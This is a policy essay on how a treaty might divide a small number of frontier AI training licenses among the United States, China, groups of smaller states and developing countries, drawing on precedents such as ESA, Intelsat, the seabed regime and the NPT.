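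The Center for American Progress treats a late-summer post by China's state broadcaster as a signal of China's conditions for the talks. The first was to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The second was for the United States to prove, through investigations and outside audits, that any rules would bind its own companies. The Center thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, partly because Illinois will require audits from 2028. But a state law doesn't bind the federal government, and the federal framework is still secret.

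### What each side would need

The United States would need an allocation that kept most of its leading developers in business. It would also need enough inspection to find a secret Chinese project early, and a guarantee that inspectors would not pass American training methods to China. Because the administration rejects international control, it would probably insist on choosing its own license holders, which national allotments would allow.

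An agreement would need to give China a way to improve its position. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and proposes that the United States threaten to restrict trade to get it to negotiate. Such a threat might get China to sign, but Japan's 1934 withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty suggests that a country may not stay in an agreement it considers humiliating. China would also need access to advanced chips, because a license is of little use to a developer that can't get enough of them for the training run it permits.

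However, China may care less about the number of licenses than these arguments assume. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers mainly want to improve a wide range of industries with AI rather than achieve AGI. If so, China might accept fewer licenses in exchange for more chips to run existing models. American negotiators would then have to decide whether they could stop China from using those chips for training.

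Other powers would need at least one license among them, or a good reason to do without one, because they could otherwise host developers that the United States and China had refused to license.

Three licenses for the United States, two for China and one for everyone else to share looks like the most promising starting point for dividing six. China would have more than its computing power alone would justify. A review every 18 months could let it earn a third license by meeting published safety and inspection conditions, so its second place would not be permanent. The main obstacle would be in Washington, where the government would have to tell two of its five qualifying developers to stop frontier training while China received two licenses that none of its developers could yet use.

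## Shared licenses for groups of smaller states

If the United States took three of six licenses and China took two, the other members of the United Nations would have one to share. Few of them could make full use of a license alone. Even the European Space Agency, which pools money from 23 states, has a record budget of €22.1 billion over three years, according to European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25*. That is about €7.4 billion a year, less than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

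States that share a license could split the cost of using it. Many states could afford the $140 million to rent chips for a single run of 10^26 FLOP, but researchers, failed experiments and the next, larger run cost far more. If a serious project needed €5 billion a year, ten states could pay €500 million each.

### What the members must settle

The members first have to agree on who pays. All members of the European Space Agency (ESA) must fund its science program, in proportion to the size of their economies, but most other programs are optional. An AI project could similarly require every member to fund training, security and testing, and let each choose whether to fund applications. If funding training were optional, a state could wait until the others had paid for a model and then ask to use it.

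Votes are harder to divide. Suppose one state pays 40% of the budget and six others pay 10% each. With one vote per state, as in ESA's council, four small states could outvote the other three members, which together pay 60%. With votes in proportion to money, the large state would need only two partners for a majority. If a decision required both a majority of states and a majority of the money, the large state would need three partners, and the small states could overrule it only if all six voted together.

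The state that hosts the data center gains jobs, tax revenue and physical control, so the other members need protection against being cut off. Two data centers in different states, with a contract that guarantees every member access, would be safer than giving each member a copy of the model weights, because every extra copy is another target for thieves.

A member that leaves can delete any weights it holds, though its researchers will keep what they have learned. It can also pay its share of contracts already signed, as the ESA Convention requires of departing states. If the host leaves, the others could lose the data center, so the agreement should require the host to keep the site open for perhaps two years. The members must also tell the licensing authority which of them will answer for a breach, because otherwise the others could blame the host.

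### How geographic return works

Members usually want benefits for their industries as well as a share of the results. The European Space Agency (ESA) has a rule called geographic return, under which each member gets contracts in proportion to what it pays in. ESA measures this with a return coefficient, a state's share of the value of all contracts divided by its share of all contributions.

Suppose a state pays 20% of a €5 billion program and its companies receive 16% of the contracts. Its coefficient is 16/20, or 0.8. If the whole budget goes to contracts, the state has paid €1 billion and its companies have €800 million of work. To raise the coefficient to 0.95, its companies need 19% of the contracts, or €950 million, which is €150 million more. The budget hasn't grown, so companies in other member states have to give up that work.

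ESA also gives more weight to contracts of greater technological interest, under the Convention's rules on industrial policy (JAXA's *Annex V*). Suppose €200 million of the state's work is routine construction with a weight of 0.5, and all other work in the program has a weight of 1. The state's work then counts as €700 million of a weighted total of €4.9 billion, and its coefficient falls to 0.71.

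The Convention's ideal is a coefficient of 1 for every member, and the members may never set the minimum below 0.8. The current target is around 0.93 over roughly five years, according to Lenz in *Times of change for European space institutions*. In the example, reaching that target would take another €130 million of work. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reports that ESA achieves between 0.9 and 0.95 for all members. That range can only be a minimum, because the members' shares of the contracts add up to 100%, so if some members have coefficients below 1, others must be above it.

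The Convention provides for a formal review every three years. If a state is below the minimum, ESA's director general proposes ways to fix the problem within a year under the normal contracting rules. If that fails, the director general must propose remedies that take precedence over those rules.

Britain shows how much attention governments pay to the figure. At the end of 2024 it had a coefficient of 0.99 and was €41.18 million short of parity, according to the UK Space Agency's *Evaluating the benefits of the UK's investments in the European Space Agency* (2025). A joint task force with ESA helped it get there by looking for more contracts and teaching British companies to write better bids. But ESA records where a contractor has its headquarters, which may not be where its staff work.

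### What the rule costs and what it buys

Most of the evidence on cost is indirect. Mario Draghi's 2024 competitiveness report for the EU called the policy "a source of economic inefficiency" (quoted in SpaceNews) and recommended abolishing it. ISPI (2025), an Italian think tank, says the policy often stops ESA from choosing the most capable supplier and splits supply chains among too many companies.

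Critics often point to the price of Europe's rockets. ISPI puts the smaller version of Ariane 6 at about €75 million a launch, compared with €62 million for SpaceX's reusable Falcon 9. But it attributes the gap largely to Europe's decision to upgrade its previous rocket instead of designing a reusable one, which it considers reasonable given how few launches Europe needed. Draghi also blamed complex decision-making and the lack of a rule favoring European suppliers, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*.

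Des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Building a European competitive edge in space* that ESA takes about 33 weeks to process a contract and NASA takes 18, but they don't say how much of the difference comes from geographic return. The industry association Eurospace, in *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, attributes the cost of geographic return to fragmentation and the large system of controls that ESA needs to apply the rule. Lenz adds that some of the critics are large contractors, which the rule forces to work with smaller and less experienced partners.

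An AI project that waited an extra 15 weeks for every order of chips could fall a generation behind, while a 15-week delay matters little for a satellite that takes ten years to build.

In return, ESA gets political support. Its director general, Josef Aschbacher, says member states have confirmed that the rule is "absolutely important" to them. ESPI's *Directors Perspective September 2024* (2024) objects that Draghi would remove a system that funds more than half of Europe's industrial activity in space, with no plan to replace the money. ESA's budget rose by 31% in November 2025, with the rule still largely in place.

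But European governments had other reasons to pay, so the rise doesn't prove that the rule works. An official quoted in The Space Review named resilience, security and independence as the new priorities. A good return evidently doesn't guarantee a government's support either, since Britain reduced its contribution at the same meeting, less than a year after its return reached 0.99.

Large economic benefits also don't show that contracts must be awarded in proportion to contributions. According to the UK Space Agency's summary, British spending returns £7.49 for each pound, but the summary also estimates a total impact of £7.0 billion and costs of £2.4 billion, a ratio of only 2.9. Both figures measure the value of taking part in ESA without comparing geographic return with other ways of awarding contracts.

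ESA is now trying an alternative called "fair contribution" in its competition for new rocket companies. ESA chooses the suppliers first and then works out what each state should pay. If an AI project chose a French team for €400 million of work and a Dutch one for €100 million, it would ask France and the Netherlands for those amounts. The project would get the teams it wanted, but a government could refuse to pay after its company had won. *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* (de Selding) reports that some in the industry already doubt governments will accept this arrangement.

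### CERN and Airbus

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, buys mainly on price. It also tracks how much each member gets back in contracts, but does only a limited amount to correct imbalances. Suppose a French company makes the lowest bid, €10 million, and France already has its fair share of contracts. If Poland has received less than its share, a Polish company that bid €11.5 million could still win because its bid is within 20% of the lowest. It would have to match the French price, so CERN would pay €10 million either way.

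CERN's members can accept an uneven split of contracts because their physicists all use the laboratory and it publishes its results. If an AI project published its model weights, everyone outside the treaty would get them too. The project could therefore copy CERN's procurement rules only if it guaranteed members access to the model in some other way.

Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership of national aircraft companies. The British made wings, the Germans made much of the fuselage, the Spanish made tail parts, and the French made the cockpit and assembled the planes in Toulouse. Each partner sold its parts to the partnership at a negotiated price, so it had a reason to hide its true costs. In 2001 Airbus became a single company whose managers could see those costs and move work between countries.

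The old national divisions within Airbus outlasted the original partnership. In 2006 German and French teams were still using incompatible design software, and wiring that didn't fit helped delay the A380 airliner by about two years. Britain's BAE Systems sold its 20% stake the same year, but Airbus still makes wings in Wales. Once a project has built a specialized site in a country, moving the work is expensive even if that country no longer owns a share.

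Airbus overtook Boeing while dividing its work among several countries, so national work shares don't have to ruin a project. But separate factories can build an aircraft's wings, tail and fuselage to an agreed design. Training a frontier model is harder to divide because it depends on one small team and thousands of chips working closely together.

### What an AI project could give back

Suppose five states each pay €2 billion a year into a €10 billion project. The project spends €6 billion on chips from companies outside the group, €2.5 billion on a data center and electricity in one member state, and €1.5 billion on work divided equally among the other four. The host contributes 20% of the budget and gets 62.5% of the €4 billion spent inside the group, so its return coefficient is 3.1. The other four states each have a coefficient of 0.47.

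To bring all four up to ESA's minimum of 0.8, the project would have to move €1.06 billion of the host's work elsewhere. That would probably mean splitting the data center among several countries. Each site would need its own power supply and security, and sending data between them could slow training.

Testing teams, safety researchers and an incident center are easier to spread out because they don't have to be near the chips. As a small precedent, ESA signed letters of intent in November 2025 on possible new centers in Poland and Norway (ESA).

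Computing time is probably the most useful thing for the project to return to its members. If the project had 100,000 chips and reserved half for its own training, each of the five members could have 10,000 chips all year, or the whole cluster for 36.5 days. A member could use its time to run the shared model in hospitals or rent it to local companies, but could not train a separate frontier model under the shared license. Members could also receive profits in proportion to what they paid. Returning computing time or profits would not force the project to hire a weaker supplier.

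### How Intelsat shared control

Intelsat, an international organization that ran a worldwide satellite communications network, paid members returns on their investment but didn't promise them contracts. Under its first agreements, in 1964, each member's votes matched its share of the investment. Comsat, a private company that represented the United States, had 61%. Western European members had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had the other 8.5%.

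Newcomers could take up to 17%, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 50.6% (83% of 61%). But important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points more. Canada, Japan and Australia together could not supply that many, so a united Europe could block these decisions.

The members replaced these terms in 1973. From then on, a member's investment depended on how much it used the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. The United States accepted a smaller role partly because it needed the other members. An international call by satellite required a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled the stations abroad.

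### MacAskill's plan for an AGI project

The philosopher William MacAskill's 2026 plan for Forethought, a research organization, adapts Intelsat to AGI. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. The plan divides ownership as follows:

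| Owner | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Open for sale to other states, companies and individuals | 23% | States only |
| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |

Members would agree not to train models above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would speed up AI development, because he wants the project to have enough of a lead to pause at dangerous moments. That lead depends on keeping other developers out, so the plan has the usual risks of a single project.

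MacAskill has since become less sure of the idea. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he gives more weight to the possibilities that AI will speed up its own development less than he had feared and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Whether the eight could restrain the United States

The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. According to the plan's summary, these decisions require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty text requires only two-thirds of the votes.

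Under the draft text, the result depends on which shares count. If the total includes only shares with votes, the American position is as follows:

| Who votes | Total voting shares | American share of votes | Extra shares needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders and the reserve | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders and states that buy all 23% on sale | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
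| All of these | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

If companies bought all 23 points for sale, the United States could pass any major decision alone, including an amendment to the voting rule. If other states bought them all, the United States could get the eight extra points it needed from those states and ignore its fellow founders. The eight other founders could protect themselves by buying just over 11 of the 23 points, provided nobody else's shares carried votes.

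The result is almost the opposite if shares without votes still count toward the total. The founders together have 67%, barely more than the two-thirds needed for a major decision. If only the founders could vote, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block such a decision by refusing to support it.

The requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree is a much better safeguard. The United States would need at least five of the eight others, so its four intelligence partners would not be enough, and the four chip countries could block a decision by voting together. This protection doesn't depend on how much equity these countries own, so the treaty should include it.

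Even then, the eight could stop the United States from acting but could not force it to act. Enforcement is a major decision that requires two-thirds of the vote, which the other members could not reach without the United States. The United States could therefore veto any penalty for its own violations.

Small founders might also lack a seat on the governing board, which is open to countries with more than 1% of the investment. The plan doesn't say how the eight would divide their 15%. If they split it in proportion to GDP, New Zealand would have about 0.2% and the Netherlands slightly less than 1%, although the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

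MacAskill adds physical safeguards for this reason. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centers. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide the key so that two-thirds of the founders had to agree to unlock them. This encryption would stop a state from using stolen encrypted files but might not stop one that seized a data center while the model was running.

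He doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches. A milder version would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only its own. If the eight owned chips in proportion to their equity, they would hold about 22% of the founders' total, and destroying them would lengthen a 100-day training run to only 129 days. If they instead owned the half outside the United States, destroying it would lengthen the run to 200 days.

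The chip countries' strongest leverage lies outside the project, in their ability to refuse to supply the United States with chips or the machines to make them, much as Intelsat's members could refuse to connect calls. This leverage would weaken once the United States had enough chips to finish the project. MacAskill's treaty would replace its interim terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner, but the smaller founders should settle their final rights before AGI exists.

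### European and middle-power projects

Smaller states could instead build a joint project without the United States. European researchers have called for a "CERN for AI" since at least 2018. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories". Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

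The gigafactories would provide computing power for companies and researchers, but would not by themselves create a joint developer. A European group with a shared license would still have to choose a developer to train its model. France's Mistral has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, but choosing it would give French staff much of the best work. France has also pushed ESA to revise geographic return, which France thinks makes its rocket industry less competitive, according to ISS Tracker's *Diverging priorities shape opening day of ESA Ministerial 2025*. Countries without a leading AI company would have good reason to resist the same argument about AI.

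MacAskill discusses an "Airbus for AGI" mainly as a threat that other democracies could use to get better terms from the United States. They might threaten to race faster with fewer precautions, or to sell their model to China. They could lose a frontier license if they carried out either threat. A shared license would give them safer leverage, because they could truthfully say they were allowed to develop their own model.

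A group could sensibly start with about eight states. It could let the training team choose suppliers on merit, return computing time to members in proportion to their payments, and limit any member to a third of the votes. Des Dorides and colleagues suggest something similar for European space defense, where willing states would pool money before the rest agreed. The United States could still break up the group by offering a few of its members a place in an American project. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands would be valuable partners in either project, and the American one would probably have the better model.

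## Reserving licenses for developing countries

Many developing countries could neither meet the entry criteria alone nor afford a large stake in a shared project. A treaty could reserve a license for them and hold it until they were ready. Governments have tried similar arrangements with seabed mining sites and satellite positions.

### Reserved mining sites

The deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction holds lumps of rock, called nodules, that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls these minerals the common heritage of mankind and puts an international body, the Seabed Authority, in charge of them. Developing countries feared that the few states able to mine would take all the best sites, so the convention reserves half of what those states find. The International Seabed Authority (2024) describes the procedure for nodules:

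1. An applicant from an industrial state proposes an area of up to 150,000 square kilometers, large and rich enough for two mines.
2. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value and hands over its survey data.
3. A commission of experts checks the values and recommends which part the applicant should get.
4. The Seabed Authority keeps the other part for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own international mining company.

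The applicant has a reason to divide the area fairly because it doesn't choose which part it gets. If it offered sites worth 60 and 40, it could end up with the one worth 40, whereas an equal division guarantees it 50.

A private company also needs a sponsoring state. Under the treaty text in the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025), that state must make sure the company follows the rules. If the company causes damage, the state is liable only if it failed to take "all necessary and appropriate measures" to make the company comply, such as passing and enforcing strict laws. In 2011 an international court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber, advised that rich and poor sponsors have the same duties, because companies might otherwise register wherever supervision was weakest.

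### The 1994 agreement

The original convention gave the Enterprise money and technology as well as sites. Member states had to finance its first mine, and mining companies had to sell it their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the equipment elsewhere.

Industrial states objected. The International Seabed Authority (2022) calls the unresolved dispute over the seabed rules the primary factor in the convention's rejection. A second agreement in 1994 removed most of what the objectors disliked:

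- The Enterprise and developing countries must look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they fail, the Seabed Authority may only ask companies and their sponsors to help.
- States no longer have to finance the Enterprise, which must begin with joint ventures.
- The company that gave up a site has the first right to join the Enterprise in mining it. If the Enterprise leaves the site unused for long enough, the company may apply for it, provided it offers the Enterprise a partnership. The waiting period is at least 15 years and can't end until the Enterprise has operated independently for that long.

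These concessions helped bring in most industrial states, and the convention now has 169 member states plus the European Union. The United States has still not joined. Developing countries kept their right to the sites but lost the guaranteed help in using them.

### Who took the reserved sites

By May 2024, industrial states and other early applicants had contributed about 1.39 million square kilometers of nodule sites. Companies sponsored by seven developing countries (Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, the Cook Islands, Jamaica, Singapore and China) had taken up 502,411 square kilometers, or 36% of that area. All seven contracts are for exploration, and the Enterprise has not mined anything.

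China counts as a developing country under these rules, although it has also contributed sites as an applicant. Part of the area that went to China Minmetals came from a site that another Chinese organization had given up. An AI treaty that copied this definition could let China compete for a license meant for countries that have none.

The smallest sponsoring states relied on foreign companies. In 2025 the contractors for Nauru and Tonga both belonged to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. That April its American subsidiary asked the US government for permission to mine in the same part of the Pacific, outside the Seabed Authority's system. Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has little leverage over a company that can apply to the US government instead.

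The information about the reserved sites was also uneven. In some blocks, samples were up to 100 kilometers apart, and the International Seabed Authority found the data inadequate for classifying the deposits as mineral resources. A poor country would have to pay for more surveys to learn what its site was worth.

Applicants for two other kinds of mineral, sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, may offer the Enterprise a stake in a future joint venture instead of giving up a site. Every sulphide applicant and three of the four crust applicants have done so. AI companies would probably also rather promise a share of future profits than give up something a competitor could use now.

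### Guaranteed positions for satellites

A satellite about 36,000 kilometers above the equator stays over the same spot on Earth. Satellites that are too close together and use the same frequencies interfere with each other, so governments register their plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). In most frequency bands, later applicants must avoid interfering with earlier ones, which favors countries that are ready to launch.

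Filing early can also be profitable for a country with no satellites. Around 1990, Tonga claimed 16 orbital positions, kept six after other operators objected, and leased positions to foreign companies.

In 1988 governments set aside other frequency bands and guaranteed each ITU member an orbital position for using them. According to ITU's *Reports Called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025), each national allotment includes 800 megahertz of bandwidth and covers only the country's own territory. The allotment does not expire. To use its allotment, a country must first convert it into an "assignment", a registration for a particular satellite network.

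Few governments have converted their allotments. Tables from ITU (2023) list 234 allotments in the lower bands, some of them for overseas territories. By May 2023, only nine of these had been converted, and they belonged to France, Bulgaria, Israel and Romania. In the higher bands, 15 of 233 had been converted. No African government had converted an allotment in either set of bands, and Mexico was the only Latin American country that had.

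A lack of money partly explains why countries had not converted their allotments, but India has satellites and had not converted its allotment either. It had instead registered seven other networks in the lower bands and four in the higher ones. The guaranteed positions are often unattractive because a satellite that serves only one country has few customers. The plan also assumes ground antennas 2.7 or 5.5 meters wide, much larger than those in common use today. A reserved AI license could similarly become outdated if it permitted a fixed amount of training compute while other holders' limits rose.

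Unused rights can also lose their value. The plan aims for a signal at least 21 decibels, or about 126 times, stronger than the combined interference. At the worst point in Malawi's higher-band allotment, the interference was about eight times stronger than the signal. The ITU tables attribute this to "implicit agreement", under which a government can be treated as accepting a new network if it doesn't answer a notice about it in time. A ministry with few satellite engineers could lose much of its country's allotment by missing these notices. In 2023 governments tightened the rule and gave countries a way to restore damaged allotments, which two countries had used by March 2025.

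African states have done better together. RASCOM, their joint satellite organization, had two networks on the ITU's list in each set of bands.

### A reserved frontier license

The seabed and satellite systems show that a country without money and staff is likely to lease a reserved right to foreigners or leave it unused. A frontier AI license would be even harder to use, because a seabed site at least comes with minerals, while the license would not come with chips or engineers.

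The treaty would first have to define which countries are eligible. It could use the definition of the Global South in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), which excludes China and Singapore. That definition would still include India, which is much closer to having a serious frontier AI project than most of the other eligible countries.

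If six licenses were divided three to two to one, reserving the last for developing countries would leave nothing for Europe, Japan or South Korea. Adding a seventh license instead would raise the total risk of catastrophe from 11.4% to 13.2%, assuming each project carries an independent 2% risk.

One license also could not support separate projects in India, Africa and Latin America. India could move fastest because only one government would have to decide. An African project could draw on up to 55 African Union members, but they would have to agree on money and votes. Latin America has a small precedent in Latam-GPT, a regional language model project led by Chile's national AI center. If the treaty reserved the license for groups of states, India could still apply with partners, and smaller countries would have a better chance of taking part.

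The authority should apply its usual safety and security criteria to the reserved license, since a stolen model is equally dangerous wherever it was trained. The authority could give the project more time and help to meet them.

The reserved license needs no use-it-or-lose-it rule, because leaving it unused for a few years would do little harm. Unlike an empty satellite position, which wastes bandwidth, an unused frontier license means one fewer project in the race.

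### Who would pay

Suppose a serious frontier project costs $5 billion a year. India approved a national AI program in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, or about $250 million a year, which is 5% of that cost. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, according to the South Centre, a think tank created by developing countries. The fund is meant to pay for skills, data and affordable computing across the developing world, but all of it would cover only about seven months of one frontier project.

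The other license holders are the most obvious source of help. If the five American and Chinese holders each lent 20,000 chips, the project would have 100,000, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the loan would cost each holder about $350 million a year, which is under a fifth of the rent if a license is worth an extra $2 billion a year. The project would still need more than $3 billion a year from its members or the sale of other licenses.

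This plan could meet the same resistance as the Enterprise, which industrial states refused to finance in the 1994 agreement. But lending chips should be easier to accept than sharing training methods, which might leak. Negotiators should make the loan a condition of each holder's license from the start, before the holders can threaten to leave the regime.

At least some of the chips should be outside the United States, so that the US government could not cut the project off.

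### Whether leasing defeats the purpose

Suppose the reserved license is worth $2 billion a year to an American company that failed to win one, and the company leases it from the sponsoring state for $500 million a year. The state gets money without building anything, but the company keeps three-quarters of the gain. If the aim is to raise money, the authority could auction the license and give developing countries the proceeds, which might approach $2 billion a year. Those countries would also avoid responsibility for a company they could barely supervise.

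If the aim is to create a capable developer, leasing the whole license to an existing company defeats it. The company would bring its own staff, train its usual model and perhaps leave when the lease ended.

A joint venture could be worthwhile under strict conditions. The sponsor would need the power to stop a training run, and its engineers would have to work on training and security as well as on local products. The authority should apply the entry criteria to the company that trains the model, because otherwise a developer that failed the safety test could train models under a joint venture's license. The authority should also have to approve any change of ownership, so that a local partner could not simply sell its stake once the license was granted.

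### The case for Global South developers

The most persuasive argument for reserving licenses is self-determination. When Anthropic switched off its newest models in June 2026 because of an American export order, a country that had built its public services around them could have done nothing about it. The South Centre reported that speakers at the AI summit in New Delhi in February called for innovators from developing countries to be "co-creators" of AI instead of consumers.

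Abungu and colleagues add an economic reason. Many developing countries depend on cheap labor for their exports, and companies in rich countries could bring that work home and automate it. The profits would go mainly to the countries that own the AI. They also warn that advanced AI could further subordinate developing countries' cultures. If these countries had their own AI developer, they could keep some of the profits and choose different training data, though foreign companies could still automate their work.

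A license could also improve a country's bargaining position, but only if the country could afford to use it. If a country pays $3 billion a year for foreign models and its own project would cost $5 billion, its supplier would have no reason to fear the project. If ten countries together paid $8 billion, they could credibly threaten to build a model jointly unless the price fell.

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could have more influence over AI safety than most researchers assume. They might host data centers that train dangerous models, or have developers who could make open models more dangerous. A treaty therefore needs their cooperation, and a reserved license could be part of what they are offered in return. But the paper also argues that developing countries helped shape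 international rules on climate change and drug patents. They did so without a reserved share of production, so acting as a coalition may give them much of the influence they want without a frontier model.

The need for models in neglected languages is a weaker reason to reserve licenses for developing countries than it first appears. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below a 10^25 FLOP threshold, so a country could build a good model for Hausa or Quechua without a frontier license. The argument would be stronger if the treaty lowered the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI proposes, because such a model would then need a license. In that case, negotiators could give language projects a separate permit for smaller models.

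### The case against

A new project would be another target for spies and thieves. Abungu and colleagues list weak state institutions and recurring armed conflict among the vulnerabilities of many Global South countries. They give these as reasons for such countries to take AI seriously, but both would also make model weights harder to protect. Their fear that AI could support lasting authoritarian rule applies to local developers as well as foreign ones. Choosing a stable host and sharing control among several governments would reduce these dangers, though shared control would also slow decisions.

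The $5 billion a year that a frontier project might cost could probably do more good elsewhere. At $2 per chip-hour, it would rent about 285,000 chips to run existing models for schools, clinics and local companies. The project might also produce a worse model than one its members could have bought. Access to foreign models and other substitutes for a license may therefore be a better first use of public money, at least for countries with few AI researchers.

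Developing countries should be able to borrow the chips whether or not they use the license. They would then benefit from using the 100,000 chips for language models and public services from the first day, while they trained staff and decided whether a frontier project was worth its cost.

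## Offering benefits to states that hold no license

Even with a shared license and a reserved one, most states would have no part in a frontier project. Under the treaty, they would still have to keep unlicensed training out of their territory, and they will expect something in return. The closest precedent is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Its "grand bargain" offered states that renounced nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament by the nuclear powers.

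### The nuclear bargain, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The five states that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. China first tested a bomb in October 1964, so a date three years earlier would have excluded it. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

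| Article | Who must comply | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Give nuclear weapons to nobody, and help no other state to make them |
| II | All other members | Do not make or accept nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | All other members, and all exporters | Accept inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use; export only to sites under inspection |
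| IV | All members | Respect every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge |
| V | All members | Make the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available cheaply, without charging for research |
| VI | All members | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm |

The duties of states without nuclear weapons are much more precise than the promises made to them. Under Article III, a state must start negotiating its inspection agreement by a set date and bring it into force within 18 months. Article IV specifies no sum of money, list of equipment or deadline. Article VI requires negotiations but sets no deadline for a result.

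A state that feels cheated under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has few remedies. It can leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. It can propose an amendment, but any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block it. The members had more leverage in 1995, when they had to decide whether to extend the treaty beyond its first 25 years. They extended it indefinitely, so they can no longer threaten to let it expire.

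### What the nuclear powers delivered

States without nuclear weapons did get peaceful nuclear technology. Japan, South Korea and Germany, for example, built large nuclear power industries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency runs technical cooperation projects in poorer countries. But Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked better for countries that could afford reactors. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, notes that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear powers delivered too little, and concludes that access to AI must be "real, funded, and early".

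Nobody ever supplied the peaceful nuclear explosions that states had been promised. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear devices to dig canals and release natural gas, but contamination and cost made this unattractive. The United States ended its program in the 1970s, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would ban peaceful explosions along with military ones. The states that had been promised explosions lost little, but an AI treaty still should not offer states mainly future technology, because that may also turn out to be useless or too dangerous to share.

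Disarmament came late and remains incomplete. The world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The number rose to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s before falling to around 12,000 today. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has given up its arsenal.

### The charge of discrimination

India objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons while forbidding everyone else to acquire any. India was one of 21 states that abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, along with Brazil, Argentina and France, according to the IAEA. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion, and has never joined the treaty, though other governments later let it take part in nuclear trade.

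A licensing treaty could face the same objection. A retrospective cut-off date would turn an early lead into a legal privilege.

Defenders of the NPT reply that it limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, only four more than when the treaty opened. South Africa built a small arsenal, dismantled it and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty was not the only cause, since many American allies relied on the United States for protection and a weapons program is expensive. But it gave each member some assurance that its neighbors were not building a bomb, and that benefit did not depend on the nuclear powers' generosity.

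This is a good argument that the treaty was useful, but it doesn't answer India's complaint that the treaty was unfair. The argument is also less persuasive for AI, because a government that doubts frontier models are dangerous will see little benefit in its neighbors' restraint and so will care more about what the license holders offer.

### What license holders could offer

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide the possibilities into resources for developing AI, access to finished models, and money. These carry different risks for the two sides:

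| Benefit | What happens if the provider stops | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|
| Online access to models | The service ends immediately | Low to moderate; the provider can monitor use and block users |
| Copies of model weights | The recipient keeps a model that becomes outdated | High for a dangerous model; nobody can recall it |
| Chips and data centers | The recipient keeps what it has but gets no replacements | High; the chips could train an unlicensed model |
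| Training for engineers | People keep their skills | Moderate; they could join an unlicensed project |
| Money | Payments end | Depends on what the money buys |
| Equity | The recipient keeps its shares unless a government freezes them | Low if the shares give no access to technology |

The benefits that are hardest to withdraw are often the riskiest to provide. A provider can cut off online access for a state that breaks the treaty, but it can also cut off a state that has complied. Dennis and colleagues warn that governments could use the threat of a cutoff to win new concessions from countries that depend on their models.

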